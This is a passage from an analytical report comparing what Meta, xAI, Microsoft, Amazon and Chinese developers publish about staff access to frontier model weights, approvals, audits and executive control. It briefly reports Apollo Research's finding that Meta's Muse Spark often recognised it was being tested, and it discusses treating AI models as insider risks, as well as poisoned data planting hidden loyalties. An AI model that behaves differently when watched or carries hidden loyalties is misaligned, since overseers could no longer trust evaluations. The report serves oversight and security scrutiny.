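In 2025 an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. The 2026 framework gives responsibility to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, which makes it clearer who is accountable if something goes wrong. They assign each model's risk level, which determines how strictly Meta must protect the weights, and they oversee access to critical models. The Chief AI Officer approves deployment.

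This puts a lot of authority in one chain of command. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director, so the director's agreement is not an independent check. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, reported that the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads the company's push to build more capable models. Strict access controls would slow that work. Under the framework, one officer "and/or" the other oversees the controls on critical models, so one person's oversight is enough.

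Meta is developing a channel through which employees can report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. It promises to protect all employees who report in good faith, a broader group than California's act covers. But all reports will ultimately reach the same people: the company's internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the director. Meta's framework has no equivalent of California's exception for reports that accuse an officer, so a report that Wang, the Chief AI Officer, had misused a model would go to him as well as the others.

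Zuckerberg, as chief executive, is senior to both officers who oversee access. Meta's filings show that he held about 61% of the shareholder votes in 2025 but only around 13% of the shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The framework relies on the board of directors to oversee compliance, but his majority of the votes lets him replace the directors.

Meta's published rules would do little to stop Zuckerberg if he asked for a copy of a model's weights, or for a secret change in how the model treats certain people. Either officer could refuse, and the directors have legal duties to all shareholders. But Zuckerberg could replace an officer who refused, and the framework contains no rule that his request would clearly break. The old wording limited access to "a small number of experts", which might have excluded the chief executive. Under the new wording, access that the Chief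 AI Officer has approved may count as authorised. None of this is evidence that Zuckerberg has made such a request.

Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026) criticises the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe. He proposes basing safety on a balance of power, with capable AI in everyone's hands. Open models and personal assistants might spread the benefits of AI widely, but they would not limit what the head of Meta can do with the models it keeps. A Chinese summary of the essay, Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), also mentions a plan for AI safety governance involving an independent board. How much the board would constrain Zuckerberg depends on whether he could dismiss its members.

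### Meta's answers to the six questions

Outside specialists have examined what Meta's models can do and how they behave. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark more often recognised that it was being tested than any other model Apollo had studied, and Meta published this unflattering result. Other specialists helped assess the biological risks. In its security passages, Meta does not mention an outside audit of who can access the weights, so the public has to rely on Meta's own account of that access.

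| Question | What Meta has published |
|---|---|
| Who can reach the weights? | No group or number; the 2025 limits to "experts" and a "core research team" are gone |
| What stops those people from copying them? | An inventory, sensitivity scores, read and write controls, and monitoring, all without detail |
| Who may use unreleased models, and what logs does that use leave? | No named users and no description of logs; regular risk assessments, with summaries for authorities |
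| Which actions need a second person? | Two officers assign risk levels, but one supervises the other; no second approval for access to weights |
| Do the rules bind executives? | No exemption for executives, but no rule that expressly covers them; the Chief AI Officer oversees access to critical models |
| Does anyone outside the company check? | Outsiders test the models; no published audit of access controls |

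## xAI's published text

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and has replaced it several times since. Its passage on security has grown from one sentence to three short paragraphs, and the newest version is the first to mention insiders. xAI has still not said who can reach Grok's weights, or which of its staff may use a model before release.

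### From "intend to implement" to a "Security Goal"

xAI at first offered only a plan to adopt security standards that would keep a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing Grok. The plan appeared in the first draft of its policy and again, in the same words, in a second draft from 20 February. xAI expected the policy to apply only to "future models not currently in development", which excluded Grok 4. By xAI's later account, Grok 4 had been in training since about September 2024. xAI promised an update within three months, but the update took about six.

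In August, xAI (2025) changed "intend to implement" to "has implemented". It also added measures against distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. An employee with free use of an internal model could also do this by collecting its reasoning, without accessing the weights. xAI named no control over staff access until 30 December 2025, when it listed encryption of the weights, role-based access and real-time monitoring for unauthorised transfers.

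The December framework still described the attacker as a "motivated non-state actor". That description includes a disgruntled employee but not one who spies for a foreign government, though xAI may have had only outside hackers in mind.

A new framework replaced the December text on 30 June 2026. In it, xAI (2026) promises to maintain a documented "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its protections are meant to stop, and to review that goal at least once a year.

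| Version | Attackers named | Security measures named |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (two drafts) | A "motivated non-state actor" | None; xAI "intend[s] to implement" standards |
| 20 August 2025 | The same | Measures against distillation |
| 30 December 2025 | The same | Adds encrypted weights, role-based access and real-time monitoring |
| 30 June 2026 | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and "other foreseeable actors" | Adds two outside standards, plus least privilege in a paragraph about users' data |

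xAI now lists more attackers but makes a weaker claim about its protection against them. Until June, it said its standards were sufficient to prevent theft by the attacker it named, and a single theft could have proved that wrong. It now calls its standards "appropriate" and says it designs its protections with the listed attackers in mind. A company could honestly include a foreign intelligence service in such a list while still expecting that service to get past its protections.

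European law probably explains why xAI's June framework mentions insiders. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a security goal that covers insiders. The framework cites the chapter in its footnotes and uses the chapter's vocabulary throughout. The framework took effect about a month before the European Commission was due to gain enforcement powers.

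xAI has not published the Security Goal itself. Outsiders know that it covers "insider threats" but not which insiders. Anthropic's standard excludes people with standing access to the weights, and xAI's goal might contain a similar exception. The EU's AI Office should learn the details from the confidential reports that signatories must submit.

### What the June 2026 controls would do

Encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk. It does less against authorised staff, because some employees or systems must be able to decrypt the model to run it. Role-based access narrows that group, but xAI does not say which roles qualify. Monitoring stops a transfer only if an alert automatically blocks it or someone responds before the copy is complete.

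xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes the company's current model family as "1.5T-scale", which presumably means 1.5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a copy of the weights would take up about 1.5 terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. xAI does not mention any limits on outbound data or on what people may plug into its machines.

In its strongest statement about access, xAI says it "tightly" manages access through least privilege, role-based authorisation and regular reviews. The statement comes at the end of a paragraph about "personal data and user content", so it most naturally describes who can read customers' conversations. It may not cover who can copy Grok's weights.

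Even if the sentence covers everything, these controls fall well short of what is needed to stop the attackers xAI lists. Least privilege is only an SL1 measure on RAND's scale. Protection against insiders comes at SL3, which also requires multi-party authorisation and an insider threat programme. xAI may have both, but nothing in its published text mentions or suggests either.

### What NIST 800-171 and SOC 2 test

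xAI says it adopted its security standards "based on the NIST 800-171 Rev.3 framework" and supports them with "SOC 2 Type II evaluations". Neither standard was written for AI, and neither mentions model weights.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote Special Publication 800-171 for contractors, universities and others that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Revision 3, from May 2024, contains 97 requirements, several of which would help against insiders. An organisation must limit access to what each person's work requires, divide conflicting duties among several people, screen staff before giving them access, keep audit logs and remove access when someone leaves. The organisation or its government customer decides many of the details, such as how often to review permissions.

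The standard does not require a second person to approve each sensitive action. NIST put that requirement, which it calls dual authorisation, in a companion publication, 800-172, which covers defence against well-resourced attackers such as state hacking groups. xAI names state-sponsored actors in its Security Goal but cites only the basic standard. A company could also truthfully use the phrase "based on" while meeting only some of the standard's 97 requirements.

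A SOC 2 report is an audit report in which an independent accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. The auditor might pick a sample of former employees and check that the company closed their accounts on time.

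A Type II report is therefore outside evidence that staff follow the rules, which a published framework cannot provide. How much it shows about the weights depends on which systems it covers, and the audited company chooses those. Customers usually ask for these reports because they worry about their own data, so an audit could cover xAI's API and billing systems but leave out the clusters where it trains Grok. xAI does not say which systems its auditors examined, and companies normally show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

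### Unreleased and unrestricted versions of Grok

xAI has twice written about internal use and twice dropped the subject. In the February 2025 drafts it intended to build in adequate safeguards against loss of control before "broad internal or external deployment". The August version left this out. In December xAI added its single sentence on reviewing risks before extensive internal rollout, but the June version has no equivalent. The June text does say that xAI will proceed with "the use of the model" only if it finds the risks acceptable, which might cover use by staff. But California's act still requires large developers to describe how they manage internal use, so the omission is surprising.

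In the 2025 versions, xAI also listed the share of its code written by its own models as something it might publish. That figure would have given outsiders some idea of how heavily staff rely on Grok. The June framework has no section on public transparency.

Model cards, the documents that accompany each release, do not supply the missing information. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published under the company's new trading name, SpaceXAI, has no section on the security of the weights or on staff access, and neither does the card for Grok 4.6. Meta's page of security "pillars" is thin, but it has more on these subjects than either card.

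The cards show why access matters. SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.5's capabilities without its usual safeguards, and it scored 80.4% on a test of reproducing crashes and building working exploits for known software flaws. It scored 65.5% on a test of practical virology. xAI's 2025 drafts gave expert virologists' average score on that test as 22.1%, though the two figures may come from different formats of the test. The public version refuses most clearly harmful requests in these areas. Someone at xAI could therefore run a version without those refusals, but the company has not said who can do so or what records it keeps of that use.

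SpaceXAI also uses Grok to help build its successors. It tested Grok 4.5 on 29 tasks that its engineers face, such as auditing training data and debugging training systems. It then used Grok 4.5 models to generate training examples for Grok 4.6, and other models to screen out "problematic traces". If an insider had secretly altered Grok 4.5, these examples might have passed the alteration on to Grok 4.6. The screening might catch it, but SpaceXAI does not explain what it screens for.

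xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says that third-party evaluators tested an early snapshot to see what the model would refuse. Burg (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* that xAI also agreed in May 2026 to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models before release. Neither arrangement is a check on xAI's staff.

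### Staff across Musk's companies

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and merged it with X, the social network, in 2025. The combined company then became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which also gained xAI's data centres, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). SpaceX listed its shares on the Nasdaq in June 2026, and xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). SpaceXAI's legal name is still XAI LLC, and the June framework is that company's policy.

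Tesla, the carmaker Musk also runs, is a separate company for now. The Business Times (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* that the two companies "have long shared executives and other resources". In October, *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026) reported that both boards had formed special committees to explore a merger. By 30 November, an agreement seemed possible before the end of the year, according to *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026), though holders of half of all Tesla's shares would have to approve it.

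xAI does not define "insider threats" in its framework or mention sister companies in the security passage. Authorised access is what makes someone an insider, so the employer's name should not matter. A SpaceX technician who services the servers that hold Grok's weights is an insider, and so is a Tesla executive with a second post at SpaceX that carries access to Grok. Whether xAI's rules treat them that way is unclear. "Role-based" access could mean a role at XAI LLC or a role anywhere in the group.

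The boundary between xAI and X is especially hard to draw. xAI publishes the algorithm behind X's main feed on the same code page as the instructions it gives Grok on X. Someone who can edit those instructions can change what Grok tells millions of people without access to the weights, and people have made unauthorised changes of this kind. Every version of xAI's security passage focuses on theft, and none mentions such tampering.

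Insider access can extend beyond the corporate group. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, launched Grok 4.5 jointly with xAI while it was still what Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, called a "soon-to-be subsidiary". The model card describes Grok 4.5 as part of a family of models from both companies but does not specify whether Cursor's staff could access the weights. AWS (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud also serves Grok 4.6 to US government customers. The framework does not specify what security xAI requires of a host.

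One clause in the framework allows xAI to offer the "full functionality" of its models to a limited set of "trusted parties, partners, and government agencies". A sister company could easily count as a trusted party. xAI's privacy policy, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, allows it to disclose some user data to "our related companies", but xAI has published no equivalent rule on affiliates' access to its models.

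Musk controls the group, and a merger with Tesla would probably leave him with a majority of the combined company's votes (Mullick 2026, *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk*). xAI's framework assigns each major risk to a "risk owner". The 2025 drafts suggested separate owners for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for insiders. No version explains what a risk owner should do if Musk asks for a copy of the weights or a change in how Grok behaves.

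SpaceX's stock market listing may lead to slightly more disclosure. US securities rules require listed companies to describe each year how they manage material cybersecurity risks, and SpaceX's first annual report should be due in early 2027. Listed companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. An employee's theft of Grok's weights could meet that test even if nobody was hurt, in which case California's act would not require a report. But the annual description of risk management can be general, so a company can provide it without saying who has access to what.

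### xAI's answers to the six questions

| Question | What xAI has published |
|---|---|
| Who can reach the weights? | Access depends on role, but xAI names no roles and gives no number |
| What stops those people from copying them? | Encryption and real-time monitoring, without detail |
| Who may use unreleased models, and what logs does that use leave? | Nothing about staff or logs; outside evaluators test some models early |
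| Which actions need a second person? | None named |
| Do the rules bind executives? | No exemption for executives, but no rule that expressly covers them |
| Does anyone outside the company check? | SOC 2 auditors, but xAI does not say whether they examine the systems that hold the weights |

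## Microsoft's and Amazon's published text

Microsoft and Amazon run two of the world's largest cloud businesses, so they had detailed rules on staff access long before they trained frontier models. Both published safety frameworks in February 2025. Microsoft wrote only about a page on security but named the teams allowed to access a dangerous model's weights, while Amazon wrote about four pages without saying which teams have access.

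### Microsoft's framework in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft still relied heavily on its partnership with OpenAI when it published the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It did not launch its first models developed entirely in-house until that August, according to Gizmodo. Microsoft therefore wrote its access rules when it had few frontier models of its own to protect.

A year later, Microsoft changed which models the framework covers and how often it reviews them, but did not change the rules on model weights. The biggest edit to the security passage removed two sentences that Microsoft had printed twice.

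| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models that Microsoft is optimising for frontier capabilities or expects to have them, and any model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models covered by frontier AI laws, and models that Microsoft fine-tunes heavily |
| Weights of high-risk models | Limited access outside core research, safety and security teams | The same |
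| Critical-risk models | Measures that "will likely include" hardened workstations and bandwidth limits | The same |
| Repeat of the full risk assessment | At least every six months | When a deployed model's risks change materially |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

### The high-risk and critical tiers

Microsoft scores each model low, medium, high or critical on dangerous capabilities such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. A high score on any of them triggers security measures "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". That wording is close to RAND's description of SL3. Microsoft uses RAND's levels as a benchmark but doesn't say which level it aims for.

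For high-risk models, Microsoft's measures include "limiting access to weights of the most capable models" for anyone outside the core research, safety and security teams. Microsoft also encrypts the weights, layers its controls in case one fails, and has testers simulate attempts to steal the weights.

Microsoft's rule on teams is more specific than anything in the current frameworks from Meta, xAI or Amazon. Meta had a similar limit in 2025 but dropped it in April 2026. Under Microsoft's rule, if someone in the sales department had a copy of a high-risk model, a colleague could see that something was wrong. But "limiting" access is weaker than forbidding it, Microsoft presents the measures as examples, and it doesn't say how many people work in core research. It also doesn't mention approval by a second person, which RAND requires at SL3.

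Microsoft bases the security tier on a model's score before safeguards, which is the right approach for insider risk. Safeguards aimed at users lowered Meta's Muse Spark from high to moderate risk, but a model like it would keep the stricter security under Microsoft's rule.

However, Microsoft promises the extra measures only "prior to deployment". It screens models for early signs of danger during training and gives every model it screens "robust baseline security protection", which the framework does not describe. Many people could work on a model for months before the high-risk rules applied to it. The threshold for those rules is also fairly high. A model that gives some help to a PhD-level expert in making a known chemical or biological weapon scores only medium, so the limit on access to its weights does not apply.

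Microsoft expects critical models to require tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging, and physical limits on bandwidth between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world. The bandwidth limits would do more against an insider than anything in the high tier, because they would slow theft even by someone with valid permission. RAND recommends such hardware limits at SL4, and Anthropic already had preliminary limits on outbound data in May 2025.

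Microsoft acknowledged that its critical tier was unfinished and needed "further work and investment". It used the same words in 2025 and 2026, so readers can't tell whether it made progress in between. The delay matters less if its models are far from critical. A model could reach that level by automating all AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

### What Microsoft's framework leaves uncovered

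The 2026 version uses the frontier AI laws to define its scope. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of Microsoft's old one, so the framework now covers smaller models. But Microsoft no longer automatically includes a model just because its own teams are aiming for frontier performance. The framework could therefore exclude an unusually efficient model that stayed below the legal thresholds, even if the old rule would have included it.

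The framework also covers models that Microsoft fine-tunes, including other companies' models, but only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third as much computing as the base model's training. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computing was used to train an outside model, it sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. By the rule of thumb used earlier for DeepSeek's V3, that is roughly as much computing as V3's entire training. Removing a model's refusals, or training it to favour one person, takes only a tiny fraction of that. The framework covers Microsoft's own frontier models regardless of fine-tuning, so the gap concerns altered copies of other developers' models.

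The framework also does not cover other developers' unaltered models, even when Microsoft hosts them on its cloud. In 2023 OpenAI was developing its frontier models on Microsoft's supercomputers, so some Microsoft engineers may have been insiders at OpenAI. The framework has no rules on what those engineers may do.

For Microsoft's own models, the framework's security examples are also limited to theft, and none deals with an insider who secretly changes a model without stealing it. The framework also has no rules for staff who use a model before release. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of tracked capabilities in 2026 but has not yet set risk levels for either, so a model could be very good at manipulating people without triggering the high-risk limits on who can access its weights.

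### What Microsoft told governments

Microsoft described its access controls in more detail in its 2023 reply to the British government. It said that it monitored its AI environments for internal as well as external threats, encrypted model weights "where applicable" and applied stricter controls to highly capable models. It also said that it gave time-limited data-centre access to staff with an approved business need, and analysed the access records for anomalies.

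In the same reply, Microsoft described a safety board it had run jointly with OpenAI since 2021. The board reviewed frontier models, including GPT-4, before release, which gave each company some outside scrutiny of its release decisions. Microsoft did not describe the board as having any authority over which staff could access the weights.

The most informative document is Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), part of a voluntary scheme run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The questionnaire asks companies how they protect their most valuable secrets, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights", and whether they have an insider threat programme. Microsoft repeated much of its 2023 answer and dropped the words "where applicable" from the sentence on encryption. It also added some new facts:

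- It follows least privilege and uses just-in-time access, meaning that staff get a permission when they need it and lose it afterwards.
- It keeps the systems where staff develop software separate from the systems that serve customers.
- It has a dedicated insider threat team within its security organisation.
- Its red teams, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, always assume that the attacker already has inside access.

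The last practice is a good one, because a company that tests only its outer defences learns little about its own employees. These controls apply to Microsoft's AI environments in general, whether or not a model has a high-risk score, so they are probably part of the baseline that the framework does not describe. Microsoft does not say how many people have access, and it does not mention a second approver. The 2023 breach of Microsoft by the hacking group Storm-0558 is a reason to want outside confirmation of such descriptions.

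### Rules for models and rules for staff

In autumn 2026 Microsoft published two texts on control and insider risk that are easy to mistake for statements about its employees. On 14 September it released one of them, a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that the draft is 37 pages long and should guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

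A code of this kind could restrain insiders indirectly, if it produced models that refused to help even Microsoft's staff do serious harm. But an employee with access to the weights could train the refusals away. Keeping AI under "human control" also doesn't settle which humans should have that control, and a model that reliably obeys authorised people will obey those with bad intentions too.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published the second text, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, on 10 October (Nadella, 2026). He argued that companies should treat AI models as they treat powerful insiders, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He wanted firms to limit models' privileges, keep tamper-proof records of the models' actions, and put the controls out of the models' reach. He also said an authorised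 person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, which he compared to an emergency brake.

Nadella based his principles on how companies manage people, and he assumed that companies already do this well. The principles would be a demanding standard if Microsoft applied them to its own staff. For instance, he wrote that no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence needed to judge it. For employees, this would mean that nobody who can alter a model can also edit the logs, but Microsoft's framework contains no such rule.

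The two kinds of control overlap, because a company that records everything its AI agents do and who instructed them can also catch an employee who uses those agents to cause harm. Nadella wanted firms to be able to reproduce how an outcome came about, but he did not ask for records of who gave the instructions. He also warned companies deploying AI that "a model provider's assurances do not relieve us of that responsibility". The warning applies equally to Microsoft's assurances about its own models.

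Microsoft's rules for staff are in less prominent places. In *Achieving our mission*, part of its code of conduct, Microsoft tells employees to follow its Responsible AI Standard when they develop and deploy AI. The latest version of that standard has separate chapters for developers and deployers and fits more closely with the company's security requirements, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. These documents are about how to build AI responsibly, and Microsoft does not present them as rules on who may access the model weights.

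### Amazon's framework and its appendix

Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* for the Paris summit and promised to revisit it at least once a year. It does not appear to have published a revision since, although it may have reviewed the text and left it unchanged.

Amazon's framework sets "Critical Capability Thresholds" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If a model reaches one, Amazon will not release it to the public until it has added safeguards. These include security measures to prevent unauthorised access to the weights or to the guardrails that keep the model from giving dangerous help. Amazon thus recognises that an attacker might disable a model's guardrails as well as steal the model. Microsoft's examples of security measures don't cover disabling guardrails.

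Amazon doesn't say what the extra security measures would be, while Microsoft gives examples for each of its upper tiers. Amazon instead describes its current controls, which it calls the baseline for "more advanced security approaches" that it is still developing. These controls apply to all its frontier models, whatever their risk level, whereas Microsoft's limit on access to weights applies only after a high score.

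Most of the detail is in Appendix A, which fills the last three of the framework's eight pages. Only one of its sixteen entries is devoted to AI development, and that entry largely repeats the main text. The others describe security across Amazon, with varying relevance to model weights:

| What Amazon describes | Applies to | What it reveals about access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and data scientists need a hardware token and membership of the right "Critical Permission Group" to reach "any model systems or data" | Frontier models | Access is limited to lists of approved people, but Amazon gives neither the teams nor the numbers |
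| Encryption of model data, saved checkpoints and temporary local copies | Frontier models | Some staff work with local copies of model data |
| Extra logs of network traffic | Frontier models | A large transfer should leave a trace, but Amazon mentions no cap on transfers |
| Background checks, as far as local law allows | Whole company | Staff with access have presumably passed one; Amazon mentions no stricter check for them |
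| Monitoring for unusual access to sensitive resources | Whole company | The examples are code, wiki pages and design documents, not weights |
| Two-person rules for "more sensitive operations" | Whole company | Amazon does not say whether copying weights is one |
| Two-person rules for all code changes | Whole company | Nobody should be able to alter training code alone |
| Decoy systems that attract hackers on the internet | Whole company | Nothing |

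The permission groups are the most useful of these controls. Amazon says it regularly audits them so that only "the smallest number of personnel" can carry out privileged operations on live systems. It also updates permissions automatically based on people's jobs and whether they are on call, so an engineer who changes teams should lose access without anyone having to remove it.

Amazon doesn't specify what the local copies contain or where they are kept. "Model data" could mean weights, training data or both, and "local" might mean a researcher's own machine or storage inside the same cluster. If researchers can put weights on their own machines, encryption won't stop them from taking a copy, because they have the key.

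The two-person rule for code helps protect against tampering. An insider who wanted to weaken a model's filters or change how it trains would usually have to edit code, and a colleague would have to approve the edit. The rule wouldn't necessarily stop someone from slipping material into the training data or replacing one set of weights with another. A reviewer might also miss a small change that looks harmless.

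### What Amazon reported later

Amazon filled in the OECD questionnaire in autumn 2025. Like Microsoft, it faced direct questions about unreleased weights and an insider threat programme. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers all five questions about security with one general sentence, copied from the start of Appendix A, and a reference to the framework. The framework mentions insider threat teams, so Amazon could have answered yes to the question about a programme, but it contains nothing on who can access unreleased weights.

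Amazon's evaluations of its Nova models don't fill the gap, because they test what the models can do. Outside firms helped evaluate Nova Premier. Nemesys Insights assessed the risk of weapons of mass destruction, and METR assessed automated AI research. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) assessed a later model that Amazon had already made generally available.

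These evaluations matter for access mainly because they determine whether Amazon has to add security. Amazon indicated in its OECD report that its models had stayed within the safety thresholds. If so, the undefined extra measures had not yet taken effect, and Amazon had promised only the framework's controls to protect the weights.

Amazon's framework doesn't regulate internal use either. It forbids public release of a model that has reached a threshold and lacks safeguards, but staff could use the same model without breaking the rule. Amazon evaluates models during training as well as before release, so it might know that a model was dangerous while employees were using it.

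### Whether length amounts to disclosure

A company can reasonably describe its general security when someone asks about its AI. The people who work on Nova are Amazon employees, so the background checks, hardware tokens and code reviews apply to them too. Controls that a large company uses every day may also be more dependable than new ones designed for a handful of models. Amazon has published far more than xAI, so Amazon's staff and regulators have more to hold it to.

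Most of the appendix still doesn't help a reader find out who can access the weights. Amazon explains how its processors avoid a class of attack, how it ships server racks and how long it keeps records of visits to its data centres (at least ten years). It doesn't explain which operations need a second person, which would have taken only one more sentence. Microsoft disclosed more about access to weights in a single clause about core research, safety and security teams than Amazon did in most of its sixteen entries.

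Amazon's text is better than Microsoft's on second approvals, and its permission groups set a definite rule that staff could notice someone breaking. But readers have to pick these few sentences out of pages about other things, and the general sentences may make them think Amazon has promised more than it has. For example, someone who reads about two-person rules and then about model weights could easily conclude that the rules apply to the weights, which may well be true but is not something Amazon has said.

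### Who decides and who audits

At Microsoft, the "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision to deploy a model. Microsoft doesn't name them in the framework or explain who grants access to weights. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to Microsoft's practices before the company adopts them. The framework is subject to internal audit and oversight by the board, and employees can report concerns anonymously.

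Amazon's evaluation team must report any model that exceeds a threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of developing it, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. "Senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) identifies Peter DeSantis as the senior vice-president who leads the artificial general intelligence unit, so such a report would presumably go to him. He would have an obvious interest in releasing the model, but the security chief and the lawyers would also know about the danger. Meta's reporting line is weaker because one of its two responsible officers works for the other.

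Both companies' procedures cover releasing models, and neither company says who would handle a request from its chief executive for a copy of the weights. Microsoft's chief executive isn't on any of the teams named in the high-risk rule, so the request would at least look irregular. Amazon bases permissions on a person's job and on-call duties, which would not normally give a chief executive access. These are inferences from rules written for ordinary staff, and someone senior enough might be able to change the rules.

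Outside checks are limited. In July 2023 Microsoft (2023) pledged that, before release, independent outside experts would test any new, highly capable model it trained itself. Under the 2026 framework, Microsoft experts, who must be independent of the team that built the model, decide when to involve outsiders. Microsoft also uses outside testers "where appropriate" to simulate the theft of weights, which is closer to a test of insider controls, but it does not promise to publish what they find. Its products hold security certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but Microsoft does not say in the framework whether the auditors examined the systems that hold its frontier models.

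Amazon cites an outside review of Nitro, the hardware behind its cloud servers, to support its claim that no operator can get into those machines. It does not mention any outside audit of its permission groups or say who carries out the regular audits of their membership.

On 1 December 2026, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a model for programming and office tasks, with open weights. Anyone can now copy Ergo, but controls on copying still matter for Amazon's closed Nova models and for the models it trains next.

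### Microsoft's and Amazon's answers to the six questions

| Question | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the weights? | For high-risk models, mainly core research, safety and security teams; no number | Members of Critical Permission Groups; no teams or number |
| What stops those people from copying them? | Encryption, monitoring and temporary permissions; bandwidth limits "likely" for critical models | Encryption, monitoring and network logs; no stated limit on outbound data |
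| Who may use unreleased models, and what logs does that use leave? | Nothing specific | Members of permission groups can reach model systems; no description of logs of what they ask a model to do |
| Which actions need a second person? | None named | All code changes, and "more sensitive operations" that Amazon does not list |
| Do the rules bind executives? | No express rule; the named teams would seem to leave out most executives | No express rule; permissions depend on a person's job |
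| Does anyone outside the company check? | Outside testers "where appropriate" and product certifications; no published audit of access to weights | Outside firms have tested models and cloud hardware; no published audit of access to weights |

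## What Chinese developers have published

China's leading AI developers have made most of their public safety promises jointly, through an industry association, whereas Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon each wrote their own framework. The joint promises include encryption and access controls only for data and don't mention insiders or model weights. Outsiders can learn which companies signed and a little about how some of them organise safety work, but the joint documents contain almost nothing about who can copy or change a model.

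### The commitments of December 2024

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contain six voluntary pledges. The alliance's secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Seventeen companies signed at the start, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu. ByteDance, which created TikTok, took part through its cloud company, Volcano Engine. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was not among the initial signatories.

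| Undertaking | What signatories promise | Bearing on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | A designated leader for AI safety, specialist teams, risk baselines, and suitable measures when they open-source a model | One person is responsible for safety, but may have no say over access |
| 2. Testing | Expert attempts to break a model before its release or update | Applies before release, so a model that only staff use could escape it |
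| 3. Data | Detection of poisoned training data; encryption and access controls for operational data | Could expose an employee who tampers with training data |
| 4. Infrastructure | Monitoring of software and hardware "used in AI system deployments", simulated attacks, and a plan for incidents | Could catch misuse of deployed systems; does not mention the systems used for training |
| 5. Transparency | Disclosure of "safety and security governance measures" and of each model's abilities, limits and risks | Could include rules on staff access, but does not require them |
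| 6. Frontier research | Research on risks from AI agents and robots, with public findings | None directly |

The third undertaking comes closest to a rule on staff access. Signatories promise that only authorised people will have access to business secrets, users' private information and databases that users upload. A closed model's weights are a business secret, but the undertaking may not cover staff access to them. Its controls apply to "operational data", and it also requires companies to stop their models from giving out information without authorisation, so it seems to be aimed at chatbots that leak customers' files. xAI's promise of least privilege is ambiguous in the same way.

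The developers' promise to detect poisoned data and deal with it promptly would help against a different kind of insider, one who plants examples in the data to give a model a hidden loyalty. But their stated aim is accurate and reliable data, and they do not promise that a second person will approve changes to the data or the model.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the Chinese commitments closely mirror those companies made at the Seoul summit. That is fair for testing and risk management, but the Chinese text has no equivalent of the Seoul promise on insider threats and unreleased weights. Unlike the Seoul promise to publish a framework, the Chinese transparency commitment has no deadline. It also does not specify which governance measures a company should disclose.

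Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both the Chinese commitments and the Seoul commitments, so they have at least promised to invest in safeguards against insiders. The other 14 original signatories of the Chinese commitments, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, have not signed the Seoul commitments, which contain that promise.

### The 2025 revision and the companies' disclosures

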